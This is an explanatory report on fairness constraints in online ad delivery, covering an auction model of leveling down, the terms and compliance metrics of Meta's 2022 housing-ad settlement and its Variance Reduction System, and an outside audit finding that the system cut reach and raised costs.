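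Now suppose the platform has to show the ad to the same fraction r of men and women. It picks the people most likely to click, so the last man and the last woman it adds both have a click probability of 1 − r. Adding the two of them earns 2(1 − r) and gives up β for the man plus β for the woman. The platform keeps adding pairs until the gain no longer exceeds the sacrifice, which gives

r = 1 − (β for men + β for women)/2.

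In other words, the common rate is 1 minus the average β, or zero if the average β is 1 or more.

| β for women | Baseline, men / women | With parity | Change for men, in points | Change for women, in points | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% / 10% | 45% / 45% | −35 | +35 | redistribution |
| 1.5 | 80% / 0% | 15% / 15% | −65 | +15 | redistribution |
| 1.8 | 80% / 0% | 0% / 0% | −80 | 0 | leveling down |

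When β for women is below 1, parity raises women's exposure by as much as it lowers men's. Above 1, women's baseline exposure can't fall further, but the common rate keeps falling. Women's gain from parity therefore peaks at 40 points when β is 1 and falls to zero when β is 1.8.

At 1.8, the platform would earn an extra 0.8 by showing the ad to a man who is certain to click, but would lose 0.8 by showing it to a woman who is certain to click. That pair would break even and every other pair would lose money, so the cheapest way to treat the groups equally is to withdraw the ad. This costs the platform 0.32 for each man and woman in the audience, which is all it was earning from the ad above the value of the alternatives. Leveling up to 80% and 80% would cost 0.96, three times as much.

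Only the last row is leveling down in the narrow sense. But in this model, women can gain without men losing. The platform could show the ad to 80% of men and 45% of women, which would be better for men than the first row and no worse for women. All three outcomes are therefore leveling down in the wide sense.

As in the lender example, leveling down is less likely when the disadvantaged group is small. This happens here because each group's β is weighted by its size. If women are 20% of the audience and their β is still 1.8, the weighted average is 0.52, so the platform shows the ad to 48% of each group instead of withdrawing it.

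### What the simulations found

Baumann and colleagues simulated the platform's decisions for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and repeated each simulation 30 times. They drew click probabilities from a distribution in which most people almost never click and a few are very likely to. The average for men was about 4.8%. They compared four scenarios:

- In scenario A, men and women did not differ.
- In scenario B, they were equally likely to click, but β was higher for women.
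- In scenario C, β was the same for both, but women were less likely to click.
- In scenario D, β was higher for women and they were also less likely to click.

In each scenario, they compared the platform's most profitable rule with its most profitable rule under each of several fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equal opportunity.

Fairness did not reduce the platform's utility, the value it gets from its choices of what to show, in scenario A, where the groups were already equal. In scenario C, where women's average chance of clicking was 0.5%, parity lowered the platform's utility by 4%. Equalizing click-through rates, the share of impressions that lead to a click, lowered it by about 0.01%. A platform free to choose its fairness criterion therefore has a reason to prefer one based on clicks.

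Leveling down occurred in scenarios B and D, the two with spillovers. When the spillovers were large, fairness constraints reduced men's exposure and left women's unchanged. In scenario B, α was 0.2, β was 0.03 for men, and β for women ranged from 0.03 to 1. Once β for women reached about 0.353, the platform's best choice under any of the fairness criteria was to show the ad to nobody.

Once β for women exceeds 0.2 in scenario B, even a woman who is certain to click is worth less to the platform than the alternative. Women's exposure is "unchanged" because it is zero both before and after the constraint. Women could keep a modest amount of exposure while men drop to their level if no women were close to the threshold, as in the lender example, but the simulation doesn't show this case.

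The averaging argument also applies to scenario B, because men and women have the same click probabilities. By this argument, the ad disappears when the average β equals α, which happens at a β of 0.37 for women. This is slightly higher than the reported 0.353, but Baumann and colleagues tested only ten values of β. At 0.353, the platform would show the ad to about two in 1,000 people according to the formula, so the difference hardly matters.

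In scenario B, the cost of fairness as a share of the platform's utility first rose with the size of the spillover and then slowly fell. The platform can't lose more than it was earning from the ad, since it can always withdraw it, while the value of the alternatives keeps rising. A low cost of compliance can therefore be a bad sign. (When Baumann and colleagues also held the total number of impressions fixed, leveling down disappeared, but the platform's costs rose.)

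### How large do spillovers have to be?

In scenario B, the ad disappears only when β is about 12 times as high for women as for men. The suggested bids that Lambrecht and Tucker collected were about 12% higher for women. A suggested bid is a price per click and β is the value of an ad slot, so they aren't quite the same quantity, but 12% is so far below 12 times that scenario B's extreme result looks unrepresentative of the average Facebook ad at the time. In the uniform example, a β 12% higher for women would give baseline rates of 80% for men and 77.6% for women, and parity would move both to 78.8%.

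However, a small difference in β can cause leveling down if the ad barely wins its auctions for men. Suppose the advertiser bids 0.21 for a click instead of 1, while β is 0.2 for men and 0.224 for women. At the baseline, the ad reaches about 5% of men and no women. Under parity it reaches nobody, because the average β of 0.212 is higher than the bid. Ads with low bids are therefore most at risk, which is worrying for housing charities and small employers, who may not be able to bid much.

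The example's even spread of click probabilities is unrealistic, because users click on far fewer than half of the ads they see. This doesn't affect the argument, because the exposure rates would be the same if p ranged from 0 to 0.1 and every β were a tenth as large. When the groups are of equal size and have the same click probabilities, no one sees the ad if the average β is at least as high as what the platform expects to earn from the user most likely to click.

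### Fixed prices and equal benefits

The model assumes that β is the same for every woman, and the most extreme results depend on this. Suppose instead that β is 0.2 for half the women and 3.4 for the other half. The average is still 1.8, but the ad now reaches 40% of women at the baseline, all in the cheaper half. Under parity, the platform shows the ad to every woman in the cheaper half and to 50% of men. Both groups end up at 50% instead of zero, and women gain 10 points over the baseline. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that fairness might cost less in practice because prices vary within groups. This variation can also make leveling down less likely, since the platform can show the ad to the women who are cheaper to reach.

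They also count every impression as an equal benefit, whether or not the user is interested. This makes sense if just knowing about a job or a flat is valuable, but counting clicks can lead to a different conclusion. In the first row of the table, the men who lose the ad have click probabilities between 0.2 and 0.55, while the women who gain it have probabilities between 0.55 and 0.9. Total exposure stays the same, but expected clicks per 100 men and 100 women rise from 57.5 to about 70. So correcting a spillover can bring an ad to people who are more interested in it. In the second row, expected clicks fall from 48 to about 28 because so many men lose the ad. If the ad is for a predatory loan, fewer impressions would be a benefit.

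The effect of leaving out an explicit auction is harder to assess. The model has no advertiser budget, so money the platform saves by showing the ad to fewer men can't go towards showing it to more women. A real campaign might use the savings that way, which would make redistribution more likely. The model also treats β as fixed, although β partly consists of other advertisers' bids, which may change when the rules do.

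Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay study this response in *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* In their model, a retailer values some groups more than others, while an employer or university values everyone equally, and both adjust their spending to the platform's policy. They find that forcing the employer to bid the same for every group can widen the gap by weakening competition. Platforms already restrict targeting in job ads. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance their audience with separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the ads for targeting a single gender.

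Yuan and his co-authors find that requiring equal exposure can work better, and can even increase the platform's revenue. INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an 'Equal Treatment' Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising Can Backfire* (2026) explains that the requirement removes advertisers' incentive to avoid competing for the same groups, so they spend more. This suggests that a model with fixed prices may overstate what fairness costs a platform. The finding doesn't show that parity alone prevents leveling down, because the policy also requires the platform to balance exposure by raising the employer's bid or budget, so the platform can't close the gap by showing the ad to fewer men.

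## How Meta's housing-ad settlement measured fairness

The US Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. In August 2018 an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint that Facebook, now Meta, was breaking this law by letting advertisers choose who could see a housing ad and by using its own software to decide which of those people did see it. The department brought a formal charge in March 2019, and Meta opted to have a federal court decide it. After long negotiations, the government filed both a lawsuit and a settlement on June 21, 2022, and the court approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied any wrongdoing and agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time.

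Meta had already restricted advertisers' choices after a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it had to keep those restrictions and drop a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. To address ad delivery, the agreement newly required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids so that the audience that sees a housing ad resembles the audience eligible to see it. "Housing ad" here includes ads for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals as well as homes.

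The settlement gave the two sides until December 2022 to agree on targets for how well VRS had to work. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court. After a short extension, they agreed in January 2023.

### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group, Meta compares two ratios:

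eligible ratio = (impressions of all ads to the group's eligible users in the past 30 days) / (impressions of all ads to all eligible users in that period)

delivery ratio = (impressions of this ad to the group) / (all impressions of this ad)

The ad's variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups.

Meta calculates the variance once for gender, with two groups, and once for estimated race, with four (Black, Hispanic, white and other). *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical paper on the system, explains it as the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for each group's share of impressions to match its eligible ratio. This measure is unrelated to variance in statistics.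 If the eligible ratios are 50% and 50% and an ad gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.10, because moving 100 of the 1,000 impressions from men to women would make the shares equal.

The eligible ratio counts past impressions instead of people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for an ad, but the women use Facebook more and each saw 600 ads last month, while each man saw 400. The eligible ratio for women is then 60%, and an ad that men and women see equally often has a variance of 0.10. The weighting makes some sense, since women would receive 60% of the impressions if Meta put the ad into these users' ad slots at random. But an ad with zero variance then gives the average woman in this example 1.5 times as many impressions as the average man.

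The formula also tolerates large gaps in exposure when the group affected is small. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and Meta never shows them the ad, the ad's variance by race can be as low as 0.10, because the missing impressions are only a tenth of the total. The ad would meet the looser of the settlement's two thresholds.

### The coverage targets

The settlement's targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold of 10% or 5%, so some ads could still exceed the threshold. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages during 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, the share with a gender variance of at most 10% had to reach 82.6% by the end of April, 87.2% by the end of August and 91.7% by the end of December.

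The table compares the final targets with the coverage for May to August 2024, as reported in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Variance | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Reached | Target, ads with 300 or more | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
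| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat all eight targets by 3 to 8 percentage points. The targets are weaker for race, where they allow almost two in five of the larger ads to have a variance above 5%. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions have no target.

### What Meta was trying to do

Meta chose to reduce variance whatever its cause, rather than try to identify and correct only the gaps caused by bias in its software. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives two reasons. The effects of competing bids, spikes in traffic, chance and demographic patterns are hard to tell apart. And people's behavior may reflect past injustice, so a system that accurately predicts their clicks can still repeat it. VRS therefore addresses gaps from both sources that researchers had found on Facebook,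 competitive spillovers and predictions of relevance.

Timmaraju and colleagues argue that matching the eligible audience is closer to equal opportunity if everyone the advertiser targets counts as qualified to see the ad. If targeting is just a rough guess at who might be interested, matching that audience is closer to demographic parity. The second reading seems more natural for housing ads, since the restrictions on targeting leave advertisers with fairly broad choices, such as an area with a radius of at least 15 miles.

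Meta acknowledges some of the difficulties. It asks whether a platform should spread an ad evenly when one group is much less interested in it, especially if the ad displaces others that group would find more useful. It points out that an impression is not the same as an opportunity, and that many housing, job and credit deals happen outside its platforms, so it may not know which ads made a difference to people. It also worries that advertisers will move to platforms without such safeguards.

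### How VRS adjusts an ad's delivery

VRS works as a loop:

1. Meta estimates the ad's eligible ratios, using a sample of up to 6,000 eligible users.
2. The ad competes in auctions with no adjustment until it has won a set number of impressions. Meta uses 15 as an illustration.
3. Meta counts these impressions by gender and estimated race, adds random noise to the counts, and works out which groups are getting less than their eligible ratio.
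4. The next time the ad competes for a user's attention, a program called the controller predicts whether showing it to that user would reduce the variance, and chooses an adjustment.
5. VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid accordingly, and the auction proceeds as usual.
6. After another batch of impressions, Meta measures again and the controller works from the new result.

Step 3 is difficult because Meta doesn't record users' race. Instead, it estimates the probability that a user belongs to each group from their surname and the census figures for their area, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Meta assigns someone to a group only if the probability is at least 50%, and it makes these assignments only for batches of users. The noise adds further protection, since without it someone could work out a person's gender or likely race by comparing the totals before and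 after that person saw the ad. The noise in separate batches partly cancels out, so it matters less for ads with many impressions.

The controller receives the direction of each group's current gap and a numerical summary of the user's past activity. It doesn't receive the user's gender or race, and Meta builds the summary without them. It also doesn't receive the gap's size, so it treats an ad that slightly too few women have seen the same as one that hardly any women have seen.

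Meta trains the controller in a simulation, where it gains a point for each impression that goes to an underserved group and loses a point for each that goes to an overserved group. Each training round contains a fixed number of impressions, so the score reflects who receives them, but not how long the ad takes to win them or how many it wins over the whole campaign.

### Raising and lowering bids

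An ad's score in the auction is

total bid = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid.

The first term is the impression's value to the advertiser, and the last reflects the user's experience. Suppose they are 10 and 2, and the best competing ad scores 20. With a multiplier of 1, the housing ad scores 12 and loses. It needs a multiplier of (20 − 2)/10 = 1.8 to tie.

Meta raises an ad's bid by a fixed multiplier rather than calculating a new one for each auction. This multiplier would have put housing ads at the top in about 40% of past auctions. Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of the system. The first either raises the bid or leaves it alone. The second either raises the bid or lowers it, using a separate multiplier that would have put the ad at the bottom in about 85% of past auctions. In a two-week test, the first version cut the share of ads with a gender variance above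 10% by 54%, and the second cut it by 76%.

The second version did better on the fairness measure because it can withhold an ad from overserved groups as well as promote it to underserved ones. Its voting rule may also favor withholding. Separate controllers for gender and race vote on whether to raise the bid, and a tie means it isn't raised. If VRS treats a tie like any other vote not to raise the bid, it lowers the bid whenever the votes are split. If an ad had reached too few Black users but too many men, a Black man might then be less likely to see it.

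This doesn't imply that VRS reduces exposure overall. Most ads lose most of their auctions, so lowering a bid often changes nothing, while raising one can turn a likely loss into a win. If an ad loses some auctions, the advertiser can also spend that money on impressions elsewhere. Only an experiment can show the net effect on how many people see an ad.

### Why zero variance can mean leveling down

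Variance depends only on each group's share of the impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad without VRS would get 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, all of these changes would bring its variance to zero:

| Impressions, men / women | Total | Variance | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 400 (baseline) | 1,000 | 0.10 | – |
| 600 / 600 | 1,200 | 0 | leveling up |
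| 500 / 500 | 1,000 | 0 | redistribution |
| 400 / 400 | 800 | 0 | leveling down |
| 200 / 200 | 400 | 0 | leveling down |

Meta explains variance as the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups, which suggests the 500/500 outcome. But neither the formula nor the settlement keeps the total number of impressions fixed, so Imana and colleagues conclude that the terms allow leveling down. Ebadolahi (2025) makes the same criticism in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies.

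The same problem arises when Meta only has to shrink the gap, not close it. To get the ad's variance from 10% to 5%, Meta could show the ad about 91 more times to women or about 111 fewer times to men. Both changes lower men's share of impressions to 55% and count equally towards the target.

The 300-impression minimum creates another way to raise coverage without helping anyone. Suppose nine out of ten ads meet the threshold, so coverage is 90%, and the tenth is badly skewed. If the tenth ad's delivery falls to 280 impressions, it drops out of the calculation and coverage rises to 100%, even if the ad is as skewed as before and everyone sees it less.

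It makes sense to use shares because an ad's total impressions depend on its budget, its quality and the competition, so no fixed number would suit every ad as a target. With shares, regulators can compare a landlord's $50 campaign with a national mortgage lender's. A measure that ruled out leveling down would need an estimate of how many impressions each ad would have received without VRS, which is much harder to obtain than a share.

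Meta also has some commercial reason not to let housing ads disappear, because advertisers who can't reach people will spend their money elsewhere. But this incentive is limited because, as in the model of Baumann and colleagues, Meta may earn as much or more by showing something else to the groups most expensive to reach.

### Repeat impressions and large campaigns

The compliance measure also counts repeat impressions as if they gave new people access. If an ad has reached too few women, VRS can correct the variance by showing the ad again to women who have already seen it. The training score counts a woman's tenth impression the same as her first. Repeat impressions might therefore be an easy way to meet the target, since some women are cheaper to reach or use the app more.

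The other weakness is that coverage counts every ad equally, however many people see it. The settlement allows 8.3% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to have a gender variance above 10%. If 917 of 1,000 such ads get 2,000 impressions each and the other 83 get a million each, Meta could meet the target with the 917 small ads alone and leave the 83 large ones uncorrected, although the large ones account for about 98% of the impressions. Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could exempt its biggest advertisers this way.

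There is some reason to doubt that Meta switched VRS off for large campaigns. When it announced the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice said VRS would operate on all housing ads, so exempting large campaigns would have contradicted the government's public understanding of the settlement. VRS should also work better on large campaigns, because it has more chances to correct its course. With batches of 15 impressions, it has 1,000 chances on an ad with 15,000 impressions but only 10 on an ad with 150. If Meta applies VRS to every ad, we'd expect most of the failures to be among small ads. Publishing coverage weighted by impressions would settle the question, and the reviewer had the figures to calculate it.

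### What the reviewer checked

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, the firm that checked its compliance, and the government approved the choice. Every four months, Meta had to send Guidehouse a report with data on each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions, including how many went to each group. If Guidehouse couldn't confirm that Meta had met the targets, Meta had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem. After two failures in a row, either side could start a dispute process that might end in court.

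Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad and got exactly the coverage that Meta had reported. It also tested how much the result depended on Meta's methods. For example, some samples of eligible users were too small, and some impressions were missing from the race figures because Meta couldn't estimate the user's race. When Guidehouse counted every ad with a serious problem of this kind as failing, Meta still met all eight targets, and coverage fell by at most 0.8 percentage points.

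The estimates of race are a bigger source of uncertainty. On artificial data, Guidehouse compared Meta's 50% cutoff for assigning someone to a racial group with a 60% cutoff. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the stricter cutoff raised coverage by 1.9 points at the 10% threshold and lowered it by 1.9 points at the 5% threshold. Meta's figures also included privacy noise, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. Meta exceeded its race targets by more than this, so the choice of cutoff probably didn't determine whether it complied. But comparing cutoffs doesn't test whether the surname method misclassifies people.

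These checks make a simple error in Meta's arithmetic unlikely. Guidehouse couldn't verify the underlying counts, because it worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. It also couldn't have detected leveling down, because it received no cost data, and the compliance data didn't include the number of people each ad reached or an estimate of the ad's delivery without VRS.

### Where the settlement stands in late 2026

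The settlement ran until June 27, 2026. Unless the court changed that date, the settlement has not required Meta since then to run VRS, meet the coverage targets or report on them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports. In the third, Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met the final targets when they took effect, in the last four months of 2023. In the fourth and fifth, it confirmed the same for the first eight months of 2024. The page has no results for almost two years of the settlement's remaining term. The department last updated it in January 2025, before the sixth report would normally have appeared, so the missing reports don't show that Meta stopped complying or that Guidehouse stopped checking.

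It is also unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. The settlement covered only housing ads, but Meta announced in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that it would extend VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States within a year. In June 2025 Ebadolahi described VRS as applying to all three types of ad. The extension was always voluntary, and since June 2026 using VRS for housing ads appears to be voluntary too.

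In its settlement with Meta, the U.S. Department of Justice gave up its existing claims for good, but its promise not to bring new cases over the same practices also lasted only as long as the agreement. If Meta has switched VRS off and the old gaps have returned, the government appears free to sue again over housing ads delivered since the settlement.

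## What happened to reach and cost when Meta's system was switched on

Guidehouse's reviews could not show whether VRS changed how many people saw an ad or what the advertiser paid to reach them. Imana and colleagues studied both questions using only the tools Meta gives ordinary advertisers. They ran the same ad with and without VRS, then compared who saw it in each case.

### The paired ads

Imana and colleagues ran six ads unrelated to housing, each with and without Meta's housing label, which turns VRS on. Researchers can't easily make this comparison with real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label them and may reject one that lacks the label. As far as Imana and colleagues know, Meta doesn't reject other ads that carry the label. They considered adding it harmless to users, since it only makes Meta's fairness rules stricter.

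They chose ads that Meta was likely to deliver unevenly, so that VRS would have something to correct. One was for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, and another was for golf, stereotypically associated with white men. Two were for Arizona State and Colorado State, public universities from an earlier audit. In that audit, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) found that Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than ads for comparable public colleges. The last two ads were for insurance and financial products.

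Each audience was a list of 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race and gender. The lists contained equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and Meta matched the people on them to user accounts.

Meta tells advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. It does report their media market, which is a region with its own local television stations. For the tests by race, the researchers made a list on which all the Black people came from one set of media markets and all the white people came from another. Any impression Meta reported in the first set must have gone to a Black person.

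Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions each, and none got fewer than 1,100, which is enough for the settlement's targets to apply to a housing ad. The researchers tested each of the six ads separately for race and for gender, and repeated each test on three audiences, for a total of 36 pairs.

### Variance fell

To calculate variance, Imana and colleagues needed the eligible ratios, which only Meta knows. They estimated the ratios by averaging the results of all the ads that ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women.

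The method is partly circular, because ads will tend to be close to their own average whether or not that average is the right target. But the estimates have some independent support. Meta had found accounts for more of the white people and women on the lists, and the matched accounts were 43% Black and 45% male, almost the same as the estimated ratios.

By race, the variance without VRS was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. By gender there was less to correct, since 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5% even without VRS. These results agree with Guidehouse's finding that VRS reduces variance, and they don't depend on impression counts that Meta prepared for a regulator. (They do still depend on the reports that Meta gives advertisers.)

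### Fewer people saw the ads

Across all 36 pairs, average reach was 9.82% lower with VRS, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher.

The lower reach and higher cost are largely the same result expressed in two ways, so the higher cost isn't a second harm. If an advertiser still spends $20 but reaches 9.82% fewer people, the cost per person rises by 1/(1 − 0.0982) − 1, or 10.9%. The rest of the increase could come from the way the figures average over pairs. To reach as many people as before, the advertiser would have to spend more.

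Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS has changed their bids, so a landlord can't see how much of an ad's cost comes from VRS. Ebadolahi calls the extra cost unnecessary because, in another of the team's experiments, splitting the budget between groups reached more people than VRS did.

### Which groups lost

A 10% fall in total reach could come from leveling down or from inefficient redistribution. To tell them apart, Imana and colleagues looked at each group's reach for the hair-product ad. Without VRS, Meta favored Black users and women for this ad, so they were the advantaged groups.

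| Pair | Advantaged group | Other group | Both together | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, audience 1 | −113 Black users | +165 white users | +52 | redistribution |
| Race, audience 2 | −268 | −36 | −304 | leveling down |
| Race, audience 3 | −221 | +41 | −180 | redistribution |
| Gender, audience 1 | −78 women | −13 men | −91 | leveling down |
| Gender, audience 2 | −202 | −126 | −328 | leveling down |
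| Gender, audience 3 | −121 | −2 | −123 | leveling down |

Both groups lost reach in four of the six pairs. In a fifth, 221 fewer Black users and 41 more white users saw the ad. This counts as redistribution under the narrow definition, although the two groups' combined reach fell by 180 users.

Three of the four cases of leveling down are comparisons by gender, which the team later corrected. The version published at a conference in June 2025 miscalculated men's reach and the cost of reaching them. The table uses the corrected figures, and Imana and colleagues say the error doesn't affect their conclusions.

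The losses by gender may also be a side effect of correcting for race. VRS adjusts for race and gender at once, and the audiences in the gender tests were half Black and half white. If VRS shows the ad to fewer Black men and women, and the additional white men and women don't make up the difference, the ad reaches fewer men and fewer women overall. The race pairs are consistent with this. On average, the ad reached 201 fewer Black users and 57 more white users, a net loss of 144 people. In the gender pairs, it reached 181 fewer people on average. The same intervention could therefore redistribute exposure between racial groups while leveling down between men and women.

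### Employment and credit labels did less

Imana and colleagues also ran the hair-product ad with the labels for employment and credit ads, to which Meta had voluntarily extended VRS. They again used three audiences.

| Label | Black users' share of impressions | Distance from the estimated 42% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

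With only two groups, the distance in the last column is the variance. Under the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above the 10% threshold and only a small part of the gap closed. Imana and colleagues infer that Meta applied a more lenient version of VRS where it had no legal obligation. They tested only one, unusually skewed ad, so we can't infer from it how most job ads fared. But the difference between the labels is large and appeared in all three audiences.

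### Was VRS the cause?

Labeling an ad as housing might do more than switch on VRS. For instance, Meta could predict users' interest differently for an ad it believes is about housing, and this alone could raise the price. The employment and credit labels offer a partial check, because Meta restricts targeting for all three kinds of ad. If an effect common to the three labels had changed racial delivery, the employment and credit labels should have changed it too. They mostly didn't, so VRS is the likely cause of the fall in variance.

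The same check would be useful for reach. If the ads with employment and credit labels lost as many people as those with the housing label, even though VRS corrected much less of their variance, something other than VRS would probably be reducing reach. Imana and colleagues reported only the racial split for those labels, but *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists data for these runs, so other researchers may be able to make the comparison.

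The two ads in each pair also went to different people, which could have skewed the comparison. Audits of ad delivery usually run both ads on the same audience at the same time, so that competition from other advertisers affects them equally. Here the two ads were identical and would have bid against each other on a shared audience, so Imana and colleagues gave each ad its own random sample of voters. Random sampling shouldn't favor either version on average, and differences between the samples have a good chance of canceling out over 36 pairs, so the overall fall in reach is more reliable than the result for any one pair.

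Inferring race from location also complicates the comparison, because ads may cost more in some regions than in others. Earlier audits repeated each test with the regions swapped to account for this. Imana and colleagues didn't, because swapping would have doubled their costs and had made little difference before. A stable difference between regions would affect both ads in a pair, so it can't easily explain a change between them.

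The results may also not apply to ordinary housing ads, for three reasons:

- **The ads were more skewed than many housing ads are likely to be.** A flat doesn't appeal to one race in the way that some hair products do. If Meta would deliver a housing ad fairly evenly anyway, VRS has less to correct and should cost less.
- **The campaigns lasted one day.** VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so it had to make up for the early imbalance in the time that was left. This may cost more than a gradual correction. In Meta's own two-week test, Timmaraju and colleagues found that the reduction in high-variance ads grew over time before leveling off.
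- **The budgets were small.** Imana and colleagues looked at almost 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta in 2024, and found that the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, most of the exposure comes from campaigns far larger than any in the experiment.

The lists included only Black and white voters from one state. The measurements, which appear to date from 2024, cover VRS while the settlement was in force, so they may not describe what Meta runs now.

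### Why both groups might lose

Baumann and colleagues' auction model can't fully explain these losses because it leaves out the advertiser's budget. If both groups lose reach while the advertiser spends the same $20, the average cost per person reached has to rise.

The average cost per person has to rise a lot before both groups lose reach. Suppose that without VRS, $20 reaches 600 Black users and 400 white users. If VRS brings the shares to 42% and 58% and prices don't change, the same $20 reaches 420 Black users and 580 white users, which is redistribution. If the average cost per person rises by 45%, the ad reaches 400 white users (580/1.45), the same number as without VRS, and any larger increase reduces reach for both groups.

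Costs rose steeply in some of the pairs. The cost of reaching 1,000 white users with the hair-product ad rose by $2.40, $10.90 and $8.70 in the three race pairs. The largest increase was in the pair where both groups lost reach, and the cost for Black users in that pair also rose, by $4.10. If the ad had cost $20 per 1,000 people without VRS, as in the example, the average increase for white users would have been about 40%, which is close to what leveling down requires.

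One reason for the increase is that the additional users cost more to reach. Meta presumably predicts that most white users will be less interested in the hair product, so the ad needs a higher bid to reach them. The ad was already winning the cheapest of these auctions without VRS, so reaching more of these users means winning more expensive ones. Repeat impressions may also use up part of the budget without adding to reach.

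But this doesn't explain why it also cost more to reach Black users in two of the three race pairs. If VRS lowered the bid for every Black user, the ad would win only the cheapest auctions for them, and the cost of reaching each one should fall. It fell only in the first pair, by $2.60 per 1,000 people.

The controller's limited information might be responsible. Because it doesn't receive a user's race or gender, it will sometimes raise the bid for a Black user, which makes that impression more expensive without reducing the variance. It will also sometimes withhold the ad from a white user whose activity resembles that of the Black users who have been seeing it. That white user is in the same position as a group-blind lender's masked candidates. This explanation fits the costs, but testing it would require the individual bids, which Meta doesn't show to advertisers.

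### How much could be chance?

Some of the losses in the table are too small to mean much. The same white group gained 165 people in one audience and lost 36 in another, with the same ad and budget. A rough way to allow for this variation is to compare each group's average change with its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance.

| Group | Average change in reach | Standard error |
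|---|---|---|
| Black users | −201 | 46 |
| White users | +57 | 59 |
| Women | −134 | 36 |
| Men | −47 | 40 |

The losses among Black users and women are several times their standard errors, while the changes for white users and men could easily be zero. With only three pairs behind each average, a real gain of 100 or 200 people for white users is also possible. So there is fairly good evidence that VRS reduced this ad's reach among the people who had been seeing it most, and no good evidence that the other group gained. It is uncertain whether the other group lost reach, so the count of four cases out of six is weaker evidence than it first appears.

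A more recent field experiment gives an idea of how noisy ad delivery can be. *Algorithm or Creative?* (Pal and Susarla, 2026) reports a week-long test of three versions of a Facebook ad, designed to separate the platform's part in unequal exposure from the advertiser's. The first version was a control. The second looked the same as the control to users, but its metadata contained text aimed at women that only Meta's software could detect. The third showed users the line "Women applicants encouraged".

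Women received 34.5% of the impressions for the control, 36.6% for the version with hidden text and 35.9% for the version with visible text. The hidden text can't have influenced users, so the 2.07-point difference between that version and the control estimates the response of Meta's algorithm. But the standard error was 1.84 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Pal and Susarla attribute about three-quarters of the shift to the algorithm, but their data are also consistent with no shift.

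Each version had about 33,600 impressions, more than 20 times as many as a typical ad in the VRS experiment. The standard errors were still about five times as large as they would be if impressions were independent. If delivery was similarly noisy for the VRS ads, a plausible standard error for one group's share of 1,500 impressions is about 6 percentage points. That is too small to explain an 18-point shift that recurred in every audience, but large enough to hide a change of a few dozen people.

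Ad placement may also add noise. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) identifies a problem with letting Meta automatically choose where test ads appear, such as on Facebook or Instagram, because the choice affects who sees them. Pal and Susarla avoided this problem by using only the Facebook news feed. If the VRS ads were placed automatically, some of the differences within pairs could come from differences between apps.

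### What Meta has published

Meta doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the study. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Meta, 2023) reports that the outside reviewer had verified the company's compliance, but that statement predates the experiment. It also concerns variance, which Imana and colleagues agree had fallen.

Meta is also in a much better position than outside researchers to measure the effect on reach. In its two-week test, it randomly assigned equal numbers of ad segments to each version of VRS and compared the results with a control group. With that design, Meta doesn't have to rely on mislabeled ads, race inferred from regions or an estimated eligible ratio. The results Timmaraju and colleagues tabulated are reductions in the share of high-variance ads. Comparing reach and cost per person across the same test and control groups would show whether real housing ads lost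 viewers, and in which demographic groups.

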